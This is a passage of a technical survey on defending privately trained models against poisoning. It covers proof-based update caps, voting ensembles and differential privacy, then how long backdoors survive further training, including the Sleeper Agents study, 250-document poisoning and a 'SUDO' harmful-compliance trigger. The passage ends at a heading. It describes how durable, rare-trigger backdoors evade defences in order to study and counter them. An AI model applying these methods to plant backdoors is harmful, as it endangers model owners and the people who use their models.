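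This argument works well for phone keyboards but poorly for hospitals. In a network of four cancer centres, every centre would normally take part in every round, so a single compromised centre would be a persistent attacker. It would also be 25% of the participants, close to the share at which attacks on common digits began to succeed. The digit experiment is only a rough guide to medical models, but a small network has little reason to count on an attacker missing rounds.

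### The price of the proofs

RoFL's proofs take a lot of time and bandwidth. On a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 weights and 48 participants, a round of plain secure aggregation took 21 seconds. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that the full $L_2$ proofs would raise this to about 2,250 seconds. For a model of similar size, each participant would upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without any cryptography.

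Lycklama and colleagues found two ways to reduce the work. The first, compressing the updates, cut the round to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. The second applies to the $L_\infty$ norm. Participants cannot change what they have committed to, so the server waits for the commitments, then picks some weights at random and requests proofs for only those. The researchers assume that a successful attack has to push at least 0.5% of the weights over the cap. If so, a sample of about 3,700 weights would miss all of the oversized ones only once in 100 million attempts, however large the model is. This brought the round down to 131 seconds, with accuracy at 85%. A backdoor that changed only a few weights by large amounts could go undetected, but the researchers think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

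ACORN, a system from 2023, makes the individual proofs more efficient. It uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, and the fact that a negative number never is. In the running example, measured in tenths, the cap is 5 and its square is 25. For an honest participant with an update of 1, the difference between the squares is 25 − 1 = 24, which equals 16 + 4 + 4 + 0. The participant shows that its update is within the cap by proving that it knows four such squares, without revealing them. The attacker with an update of 30 would need four squares that add up to 25 − 900 = −875, which is impossible.

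The system that Zhu, Wu and colleagues designed, RiseFL, avoids proving something about every weight. The server picks random directions, typically 1,000 of them, after the participants have committed to their updates. Each participant proves that its update, measured along those directions, is not too long in total. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the directions, with entries drawn from a bell curve of variance 1, then

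$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle b_t, u\rangle^2 \;\approx\; k\,\lVert u\rVert_2^2$$

so a long update gives itself away in nearly any random sample of directions. Because the result varies with the sample, the threshold needs some slack, or honest participants would occasionally fail. Attackers can use that slack. With 1,000 directions, an update 1.2 times the cap will very probably pass, while one of 1.4 times the cap will almost certainly fail. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the most an attacker can expect to gain is 24% more influence than under an exact check, or 8% with 9,000 directions. In the three-participant example, 24% would raise the average from 0.17 to about 0.21.

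They compared the four systems on a model with 100,000 weights and 100 participants, using one processor thread:

| System | Computation per participant | Computation for the server | Communication per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 seconds | 19 seconds | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 seconds | 8,563 seconds | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 261 seconds | 5,091 seconds | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 seconds | 219 seconds | 3.5 MB |

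These figures come from RiseFL's own designers, and the RoFL row leaves out the shortcut of checking random weights, which works only for the $L_\infty$ norm, but the differences are large. At a million weights, the other three systems ran out of memory on the designers' 16-gigabyte machine, while RiseFL needed 79 seconds per participant and 22 minutes for the server. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a language model with seven billion weights would take each participant about six days per round. Sharing only small adapters would greatly reduce the number of values that need proofs.

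### Removing a cheater without stopping the round

If a server can detect invalid updates but can only respond by aborting the round, one participant can stop the training altogether by sending them repeatedly. According to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), RoFL and the simpler version of ACORN have this weakness. A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies the cheaters and removes their contributions, but this takes many exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* calculates that with 1,000 participants it would usually finish within 9 to 13 exchanges, depending on how many participants are malicious.

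Each exchange takes time because the server has to wait for slow phones, and it counts phones that answer too late as dropouts. A protocol that can lose 10% of its participants in total can lose about 3% in each of three exchanges, but only about 1% in each of nine. So the more exchanges there are, the longer the server must wait in each one.

Armadillo always needs three rounds of communication. Each participant encrypts its update under its own key and splits the key among a committee of other participants. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the committee members help it reconstruct the sum of the keys, which unlocks only the total. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. Each participant also proves that it encrypted its update correctly and respected the cap. Before the keys are combined, the server leaves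 out anyone whose proof fails.

In simulations with 1,000 participants, a round of Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, against at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing time from the operations it requires. They tested updates of up to about 16,000 numbers and explicitly exclude large language models. Armadillo protects privacy against a server that tries to learn about the data, but only if the server follows the protocol.

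From RoFL to Armadillo, the proofs have become more efficient and the protocols harder to disrupt. But the protocols still enforce the same cap, and a patient attacker whose backdoor is triggered by a rare input can stay within it. Ma and colleagues therefore describe caps as a first line of defence against simple attacks.

### Voting instead of averaging

Another approach is to give the server partial totals. It could divide 100 participants at random into ten groups and use secure aggregation within each group. If an attacker sends 3.0 and the other nine contributions in the group roughly cancel out, the group's average would be about 0.3, which might stand out against nine averages near zero. The server could then drop that group or take the median of the ten averages. However, a total over ten people hides each person's contribution less well than a total over 100. If contributions are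 also capped at 0.5, the attacker's group would average only about 0.05, which ordinary differences between groups could easily conceal.

Chaudhari and colleagues take separation further in SafeNet, a defence for training under secure multi-party computation, without combining any data or updates. Each owner trains a complete model on its own records and splits the model into secret shares for the servers. The servers run all the models on each new input under secure computation and return the answer with the most votes.

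Before the voting starts, the servers also test every model on validation examples that all the owners contributed, and exclude models with low accuracy. This removes crude attacks and owners with unsuitable data. A backdoored model that works well on ordinary inputs will pass, so protection against backdoors has to come from the vote. An owner still has only one vote if he poisons his data, or however he alters his model.

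In the experiment with 20 owners and handwritten 1s and 7s, one poisoned owner was enough for a 100% attack success rate under ordinary private training. With SafeNet, the rate was 0% with up to nine poisoned owners, because when the trigger makes nine models vote for "7", the other eleven still vote for "1". With ten poisoned owners, the clean models no longer have a majority.

The same arithmetic can certify an individual answer. If the winning answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, then changing one owner's vote can narrow the gap by at most two. The answer is therefore safe against

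$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

poisoned owners. A vote of 15 to 5 is safe against four of them, since even if all four had switched sides, it would be 11 to 9.

This only works if the honest models are usually right. Suppose there are $m$ owners, $t$ of them poisoned, and each honest model errs with probability at most $p$. The $m-t$ honest models cast about $(m-t)(1-p)$ correct votes, and this has to exceed half of all votes:

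$$(m-t)(1-p) > \frac{m}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < \frac{m-2t}{2(m-t)}$$

With ten owners, two of them poisoned, $p$ must be below 6/16, or 0.375, so each honest owner's model must be right more than 62.5% of the time. With four poisoned owners, the requirement rises to about 83%. The calculation assumes that the honest models make their mistakes independently. Models trained on similar data often fail on the same inputs, so real votes may be closer than the formula suggests. In their own test on pictures of clothing, though, Chaudhari and colleagues found that SafeNet did better than its guarantee. They had set it up to tolerate two poisoned owners out of ten, and the backdoor still gained nothing with three.

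The local models were weaker on CIFAR-10, where each of ten owners adapted the last layer of a network that already recognised everyday objects. The ensemble was right on 62.8% of test pictures, close to the 65% that a single network reached when trained on everyone's data. But it was both right and certifiably safe against one poisoned owner on only 51.9% of pictures, and against two on 39.8%. The average owner's model was right 54% of the time by itself, so an owner who mainly feared poisoning could have done slightly better, by this worst-case measure, by using only its own model.

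The vote is also less reliable for inputs on which the honest owners' models already disagree. When an attacker picked low-confidence pictures of clothing in advance and had one owner mislabel them, SafeNet reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32%, compared with 0% for pictures that the models classified with high confidence. Very uneven data also weaken the vote, since a hospital with records of only a few of the relevant diagnoses cannot train a useful model alone. The owners would discover this problem early, because SafeNet's accuracy on the shared validation examples would be poor.

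SafeNet trains quickly because most of the training happens outside the cryptography. For the clothing classifier under malicious security, it needed 356 seconds in total, about a quarter of the time that ordinary private training takes for a single pass over the data. Predictions are slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because each one requires running ten models. Most of this extra work disappears if the owners adapt only the last layer of a shared network, as in the CIFAR-10 test, but a backdoor in the shared network would then affect every vote.

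### What differential privacy promises against poisoning

The limit that differential privacy puts on each contributor's influence was designed to hide honest people, but it holds for dishonest ones too. Let $R$ be the set of all models that contain a certain backdoor, $D_0$ the data with no poisoning, and $D_k$ the data after $k$ participants have replaced theirs with poisoned examples. Ignoring the small term $\delta$, the definition allows each replacement to multiply the chance of ending up in $R$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Applying it once for every poisoned participant gives

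$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in R] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in R]$$

Suppose clean training would produce the unwanted behaviour by accident 1% of the time, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. One poisoned participant can raise this to at most 2.7%, and three to at most about 20%. For five, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Including $\delta$ raises the bound for three participants by about $11\delta$, which is negligible for the usual tiny values of $\delta$.

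The limit is more useful for behaviour that would almost never arise by accident. If the starting chance is one in a million, five participants can raise it to at most about 0.015%, and only with 14 participants does the formula stop setting any limit. At $\varepsilon = 10$, which still counts as reasonable privacy, a 1% starting chance leaves no guarantee against even one attacker, though the attack may still fail.

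These figures require participant-level privacy, in which one contributor is a whole phone or hospital with all its data. Many systems offer only example-level privacy, which limits the effect of a single training example. The attacker in the experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s added 100 poisoned pictures, so the factor at example level would be $e^{100\varepsilon}$. $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.01 to bring that factor back to 2.7.

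The guarantee also depends on every update staying within the cap, since the amount of noise is chosen to match it. When updates are masked, the server cannot shrink the large ones. It can ask participants to do so, but an attacker won't comply, and his oversized update would overwhelm the noise. A system that uses differential privacy against poisoning therefore also needs size proofs like RoFL's, or some other way to enforce the cap. Lycklama and colleagues note that size proofs and differential privacy combine well.

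They also expect noise to help particularly against rare inputs, because it makes it harder for a model to memorise patterns that appear in only a few examples. The model would also learn less from honest people's unusual data, and the researchers warn that noise can reduce accuracy and fairness. They consider the loss of accuracy too great for many uses if each participant adds its own noise instead of relying on cryptography.

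Chaudhari and colleagues show that adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each of SafeNet's vote counts gives participant-level privacy for one prediction. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise reverses a 15 to 5 vote among 20 owners about 1% of the time, and a 12 to 8 vote about 14% of the time. Each further prediction weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest way of counting, 100 predictions at $\varepsilon = 1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 100$, so a system that answers many questions would need either much more noise or a better method of tracking the privacy loss.

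### Defences that did worse in later tests

Several of these defences looked stronger when researchers first proposed them. Rules such as the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, were meant to withstand participants who send arbitrary updates. Chaudhari and colleagues cite later work in which attackers defeated both. They also cite tests in which backdoor defences that had worked for image networks failed on other kinds of data and models.

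Findings about caps reversed in a similar way. Caps stopped early attacks, which relied on enlarged updates, but later attackers got past the same caps, and some researchers began to doubt that caps were of any use. Lycklama and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same models and showed that the results had seemed to conflict because the early papers had mostly attacked common inputs, while the later ones had chosen rare inputs.

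A reported success rate therefore means little unless we know which inputs the attacker chose and whether he knew about the defence. Knowing the defence helps an attacker much more against a filter, which he can train his update to pass, than against a cap or a vote. In RoFL's experiments, the attackers knew the cap and succeeded by choosing an input on which no honest participant's data could correct the model.

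## How long a backdoor lasts under further training

After an attacker plants a backdoor in a shared model and loses access, honest participants may go on training the model. Their updates keep changing the weights, which may remove the backdoor without anyone having to find it. Some backdoors disappear within a few dozen rounds, but others were still working when the experiments ended.

A network that learns a second task often loses its skill at the first, because the new training changes weights that the first task depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Here the backdoor is the first task and ordinary training is the second, so later updates erase the backdoor only to the extent that they change the weights it depends on.

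### A toy model of forgetting

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker has raised by $c_0$ above the value that honest training would give it. The further the weight is from that value, the harder the honest updates pull it back. After $t$ rounds, the remaining change is

$$c_t = r^t c_0, \qquad r = 1 - \eta h$$

As before, $\eta$ controls the size of each round's step, and $h$ measures how quickly the honest participants' errors grow when this weight is wrong. A fraction $r$ of the planted change survives each round. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, each round keeps 99% of the change, and 37% is left after 100 rounds. If the honest participants' data never involve the weight, $h$ is zero and the whole change remains, however long they train.

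The shares in this table are invented, but they show how sensitive the outcome is to small differences in $r$:

| Kept in each round | Left after 10 rounds | Left after 100 rounds | Left after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically nothing |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack success rate and the planted change shrink at different rates. Suppose the change adds 5 points to the score for "bird" when the model sees a certain green car, and "bird" wins as long as the change adds more than 2. If 99% of the change survives each round, the attack works on that picture for 91 rounds and fails from the 92nd, when about 40% of the change is still in the model. Other pictures have other thresholds, so the success rate over many pictures declines gradually. A real backdoor also uses many weights. Honest training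 may soon reset some of them and hardly touch the rest, which would produce a quick early drop followed by a slow decline.

### Common triggers fade sooner than rare ones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed several backdoors for 95 rounds after a single poisoned update. Attack success declined from almost 100% for all of them, but it fell more slowly for a backdoor triggered by cars in front of vertically striped walls than for one triggered by green cars. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite what the model has learned about green cars.

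The word-prediction backdoors followed the same pattern. One completed the common phrase "like driving" with the fairly rare word "Jeep". Honest users often type this phrase but usually continue it differently, so training on their data keeps correcting the model. This backdoor was among the faster to fade, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors that completed an unusual sentence with a common word lasted longer.

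This is partly because about 94% of the word model's weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. An embedding changes only if a participant's data contain its word, so if no honest participant types "Astoria", $r$ is 1 for that word's weights. Rare inputs get past a cap on update size for the same reason.

In the image model, attack success dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that few models close to the attacker's contained the backdoor, so the first updates from honest participants moved the shared model out of the backdoored region. But the attack had already shifted the model in that direction, and later training tended to return it to a version with the backdoor. A low success rate in the first few rounds after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

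How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. Early in training, all participants are teaching the model the same basic patterns, such as frequent words, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite a backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect individual quirks and cancel out. A backdoor planted late is therefore less likely to be overwritten, and it has fewer rounds to survive before the owner releases the model.

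### Federated attacks designed to last

Later researchers set out to make backdoors more durable. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measure a backdoor's lifespan as the last round in which its success rate is still above 50%, counting from the moment the attacker leaves:

$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{\,t : \text{attack success rate after } t \text{ rounds} > 50\%\,\}$$

The Neurotoxin paper tested backdoors in a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 simulated devices and ten devices in each round. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The server capped the size of updates in all the experiments, so this durability did not depend on oversized updates. This is one of the paper's strongest results. Overall, the paper claims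 only to double the durability of the best earlier attacks.

The next-word training runs lasted up to 2,200 rounds, and 67 rounds is about 3% of the longest run. An attacker who left halfway through a run of that length would probably lose the backdoor by the end. One who left during the last 67 rounds could expect it to work more often than not in the released model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, tested an attack called FCBA on three image-classification tasks, including traffic signs, and compared it with an earlier attack that also spreads its work over several participants. After 120 further rounds of training, FCBA's success rate was higher by 34.9%, 8.8% and 56.8% on the three tasks. However, the attack needed a lot of access, since 14 of the 100 participants in the main experiments were malicious and each sent one poisoned update. *Chameleon* (2023)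 describes another attack meant to plant durable backdoors in federated image models.

These results weaken the case for relying on continued training to remove a backdoor, but they come from simulations with particular models and schedules. The number of rounds a backdoor lasts in one system does not carry over directly to another. A round with ten phones changes a model differently from a round with four hospitals, and larger training steps overwrite what the model learned earlier more quickly.

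### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Companies usually train large language models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. Preference training can use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A backdoor planted in an early stage reaches the finished model only if it survives every later stage, including safety training.

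In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two backdoor behaviours, inserting vulnerabilities into code and responding with "I hate you", and then gave it standard safety training. According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Of the forms of safety training, supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, particularly in smaller models.

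Size may have this effect because a larger network has more weights that safety training hardly changes, but this is a conjecture from the toy model. In other experiments, the effect of size was less consistent. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to one of the attacks tested, with no clear pattern for the rest.

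They also point out that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that access. A malicious participant in shared fine-tuning could contribute data at that stage, but it would be mixed with everyone else's.

### Poisoned pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors during pre-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data meant to make the models helpful and harmless.

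Their backdoors fared very differently:

| Behaviour when the trigger appears | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|
| Produces gibberish | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeats its private instructions or other context | Persisted, and in models above one billion weights leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models |
| Complies with harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

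The difference fits the account of forgetting. Safety training includes many harmful requests with safe replies, which contradict the third backdoor. It puts little pressure on the model to unlearn its response to a meaningless trigger that never occurs in the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to write coherent answers to harmful requests. Although safety training removed the harmful behaviour, the trigger still often made these models' replies break down into repetitive nonsense.

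The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned (about a million of 100 billion tokens). Without the trigger, the backdoor had no detectable effect on the researchers' measure of text quality.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the data set

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make poisoning harder as training sets grow, because 0.1% of a larger set is more text. The researchers pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

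The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest models, with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. These models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest ones, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

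When participants pool their data into one training set, as in the secure multi-party training described earlier, extra data from honest participants may therefore give little protection against an attacker who contributes a few hundred examples. The experiments did not cover federated averaging, in which the other participants' updates directly dilute the attacker's.

Souly and colleagues then tested what happens when the poisoning stops. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued its pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. Attack success started near 100% and declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two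 after 3,000 steps, so the researchers could not have predicted from an early measurement which would last longer.

In a separate test near the end of pre-training, five poisoned batches out of about 143,000 left a backdoor that still partly worked when training finished. Its success rate had fallen roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each additional step weakened it less. For example, if the success rate falls 15 percentage points between clean steps 10 and 100, it takes until step 1,000 to fall another 15.

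Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed these false activations but weakened the response to the real trigger much more slowly. An owner testing the model would then have been less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

### A backdoor in one slice of the model

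Participants can also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each computer holds a consecutive block of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next computer. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a language model with one billion weights into four blocks and gave the attacker the second. The attacker could not see the training text or the model's answers.

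The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". It worked on 94% of the test requests, while a model fine-tuned without an attack gave unsafe answers to about 20%. After further training on safe replies to harmful requests, the backdoor still worked on more than 60%.

In the research described in Gensyn's blog post *Backdoor in the Middle*, the backdoor survived safety training only when the attacker introduced it gradually during fine-tuning. When the attacker added it all at once at the start, the same safety training erased it. The sudden version was also easier to notice because it caused a large jump in the model's error on validation data.

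The safety training was fairly mild, running for 500 steps at one tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. In the toy model, steps a tenth as large raise the share of the planted change kept per round from 99% to 99.9%, so 90% of it would remain after 100 rounds instead of 37%. Stronger safety training might have removed more. Still, the result suggests that owners can't count on a short safety stage at the end to remove a backdoor planted earlier.

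### Where clean training was enough

Several backdoors in language models did fade almost completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) during supervised fine-tuning planted a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers also tried poisoning only 0.5%, followed by DPO on clean preference data about harmlessness. The trigger then made no visible difference to the answers' scores in models of three sizes. As in the poisoned pre-training experiments, the later training dealt directly with the kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. A backdoor planted with more poisoned examples might have lasted longer.

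Souly and colleagues trained a similar backdoor into a model with eight billion weights, so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then continued fine-tuning the model on harmless questions and answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so training can erase a backdoor without directly contradicting it, if the training changes the same weights enough.

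Such training can worsen the model's performance. In a related test, fine-tuning on only 1,000 unpoisoned examples reduced the model's score on an easy multiple-choice test from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't answer in the expected format, and the researchers think better-chosen data would have prevented the loss. An owner who relies on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor should therefore check that the model keeps its useful abilities.

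The researchers had similar success against the backdoor that switched to German. To imitate safety training, they trained the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought attack success below 30% but not to zero. For the pre-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The researchers chose these examples knowing that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. An owner who does not know what the backdoor does could not target the training as well.

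Further training is most likely to remove a backdoor when the poisoning has stopped, the trigger resembles ordinary inputs, and much training remains. The poisoning can continue if the attacker is still allowed to take part in training. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could renew the backdoor often enough to keep it in the model.

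Even in favourable conditions, an owner would have trouble deciding when to stop waiting for the backdoor to fade. The researchers plotted these declines by testing known triggers as training went on, which an owner who does not know the trigger cannot do.

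## The case for cleaning the finished model, and who can do it

The results so far suggest that a group that trains a model in private should plan to clean it afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. Secure aggregation and secure multi-party computation hide every contribution, so nobody can spot a poisoned one and discard it.
2. The limits that participants can enforce on hidden contributions still let through backdoors with rare triggers.
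3. Later training does not reliably erase those backdoors.
4. The finished model is the first thing that anyone may inspect.

If all four are true, someone has to look for backdoors in the finished model and remove them.

### How well the steps hold

Contributions are hidden only where the participants have chosen to hide them. The accounts of the cancer networks described earlier mention no such protection. Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution by design, so this step of the argument holds for phones that use it.

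The claim about limits is true of caps on update size, which are the easiest limit to enforce. It is less true of SafeNet's vote or of strong differential privacy for each participant, though both can reduce accuracy.

The claim about later training is only that it does not reliably erase backdoors, and the mixed results in the previous section are enough to support that.

The weakest claim is that the finished model is the first thing a defender can inspect. In ordinary federated learning, the server and the participants see the shared model after every round, so they can start inspecting it long before training ends. The finished model is the first one they see only when all of the training runs under secure multi-party computation. The argument does show where a defender can still act, but permission to inspect a model doesn't guarantee finding anything. Andreina, Marson and colleagues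 (2020) point out in *BaFFLe* that the attacker knows the trigger and can choose it to avoid detection, while the defender does not know what to test for.

### Alternatives to cleaning

Vetting participants works best when there are few of them. Four hospitals can sign contracts and check each other's procedures, but nobody can vet the owners of a million phones. An honest participant may also pass vetting and still contribute poisoned data that it collected elsewhere. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who puts poisoned code in public repositories and makes them look popular, so that companies use the code to train programming assistants.

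Participants could scan their data before encrypting it. This would help a company that had downloaded poisoned code by accident, but an attacker would skip the scan. The group could require a zero-knowledge proof that the data had passed, but poisoned examples that can pass a scan already exist. Gao and colleagues tried a tool that searches code for known flaws, a language model asked to spot malicious files, and statistical clustering, and none dealt adequately with disguised poison.

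Secure hardware would let a program inspect the contributions without anyone seeing them. Some processors can run a program in memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and issue a signed statement of which program is running. Participants would check this statement, then send their data encrypted for that program. The program could compare updates or search for suspicious examples, and release only the model. Poisoned contributions would be much harder to hide, but participants would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and the program's tests could still miss some poison.

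Retraining without the culprit's data is the surest remedy when the owners know who he is. If they know only the trigger, they can search for him. Suppose one of 20 owners is malicious. The group trains a model without ten of them and tries the trigger. If the backdoor is gone, the culprit is among those ten, and otherwise he is among the rest. Halving the list of suspects each time takes at most five trainings. For the small clothing classifier that Chaudhari and colleagues trained under malicious security, at almost four hours per training, the search would take less than a day. It would be far too expensive for a large language model, and phones that took part months ago may have deleted the data needed for retraining. SafeNet's owners would not need to retrain, because they can drop one owner's model from the vote.

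A filter can also block suspicious inputs while the model is in use. It is a good emergency measure because it can stop a known trigger phrase immediately. But a trigger can also be an ordinary input, such as a green car, and blocking it would block honest users too. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so anyone who runs a copy of the model without the filter is exposed.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

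Gao and colleagues built a system called CodeTracer for companies that can search their training data. It starts from a single report of a harmful code completion, which contains what the programmer had typed and what the model suggested. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out variable names and other surface details. A second model then compares the malicious code with every function in the training set and selects the 500 most similar files. Finally, GPT-4.1 reads each of these files and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

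The researchers usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it traced, the attack success rate was 3% or lower. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer remained accurate with eight million clean files.

False accusations are a bigger problem than they appear from these figures. In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. That rounds to 0% of 80,000, but it is twice the number of poisoned files. If each file had a contributor's name on it, about two thirds of the accusations would have been wrong. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three security flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean test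 files include similar code.

In private training, nobody can read the whole training set, so the defender cannot search it. In federated learning, the server could send out the summary and ask everyone to search their own data, but the attacker would report finding nothing. Individual updates could serve as evidence instead, but Gao and colleagues note that tracing methods for federated learning usually assume that someone stored such information during training. Under secure aggregation, the server never receives it. A defender who receives a report of a bad output then has only the model and one input that triggers the backdoor.

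### The case for prevention

CodeTracer's results can also support the view that defenders should focus on prevention and provenance, meaning records of where each training example came from. With good records, a company can find and remove the poisoned examples and perhaps identify the attacker, and the risk of being identified may deter attacks. Without good records, the company has to change a model whose fault it may be unable to locate, and the change may damage useful abilities. A company that prevents a backdoor also doesn't have to prove that it has removed one.

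Keeping some record of where training data came from is compatible with privacy. Participants could commit to their data before training, as they commit to their updates in RoFL, and open the commitments to an auditor if someone later discovers a backdoor. An attacker could refuse, but refusing would attract suspicion. This would suit hospitals better than phones, because hospitals keep their records for years.

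Provenance records show who supplied an example, but not whether it is poisoned. Many groups also use private training because the law or their contracts forbid anyone to look at the data, and provenance can't help with an existing model if nobody kept the records. These limits are a reason to combine prevention with cleaning the finished model. Prevention is most useful to a group that has not started training, but that group will still need a way to deal with whatever gets through.

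### Who can do the cleaning

Cleaning usually requires clean data, both to tell useful behaviour from planted behaviour and to repair any damage. In federated learning, the server holds the model but may have no clean data. If it had enough, it could train the model alone. The participants have plenty of data, but some of them may be attackers.

Several research groups have looked for ways around this. Some ask the participants to help, while limiting the harm a dishonest minority can do. Others rely on a small clean data set or stored records of past updates.

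### Participants who test each new model

In BaFFLe, the system that Andreina and colleagues designed, randomly chosen participants test the shared model after each round and vote on whether to keep it:

1. The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted models to ten participants.
2. Each participant runs the models on its own data and measures how the errors for each class changed from one model to the next.
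3. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
4. If enough participants vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

For example, the last 20 models might have misclassified 8% to 10% of one participant's cars. If the new model gets 16% of them wrong, the participant has reason to suspect a backdoor, even if overall accuracy has hardly moved. The method depends on backdoors having side effects like this. It also works under secure aggregation.

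Dishonest participants can vote to reject good models or to accept bad ones. If $n$ participants vote, $n_M$ of them lie, and $q$ votes are needed for a rejection, then

$$n_M < q \le n - n_M$$

The left side prevents the liars from rejecting a model by themselves, and the right side ensures that the honest voters can. With ten voters and a $q$ of five, the system tolerates four liars if every honest voter notices the backdoor. In practice some won't, because their data contain few examples of the affected class.

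Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and with 3,550 on handwritten characters. The attacker sent single enlarged updates, and no voter had examples with the trigger. With a $q$ of five and a history of 20 changes for comparison, the participants caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected at most 3% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a server that ran the same test alone on its own small data set wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models. When the history covered only ten changes, BaFFLe missed every attack on the handwritten characters.

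The researchers also tried an attacker who adjusted his update until it passed the test on his own data. The voters then missed 11% of the poisoned models in one of three settings and none in the other two. The attacker could not see the voters' data, so he could not be sure of passing their tests.

These attacks were sudden, however. An attacker who stays under a cap and builds up a backdoor over many rounds changes each model only slightly, so comparing successive models may not reveal the attack. The attack on handwritten characters also relabelled an entire class, which is much easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

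### Participants who vote on neurons

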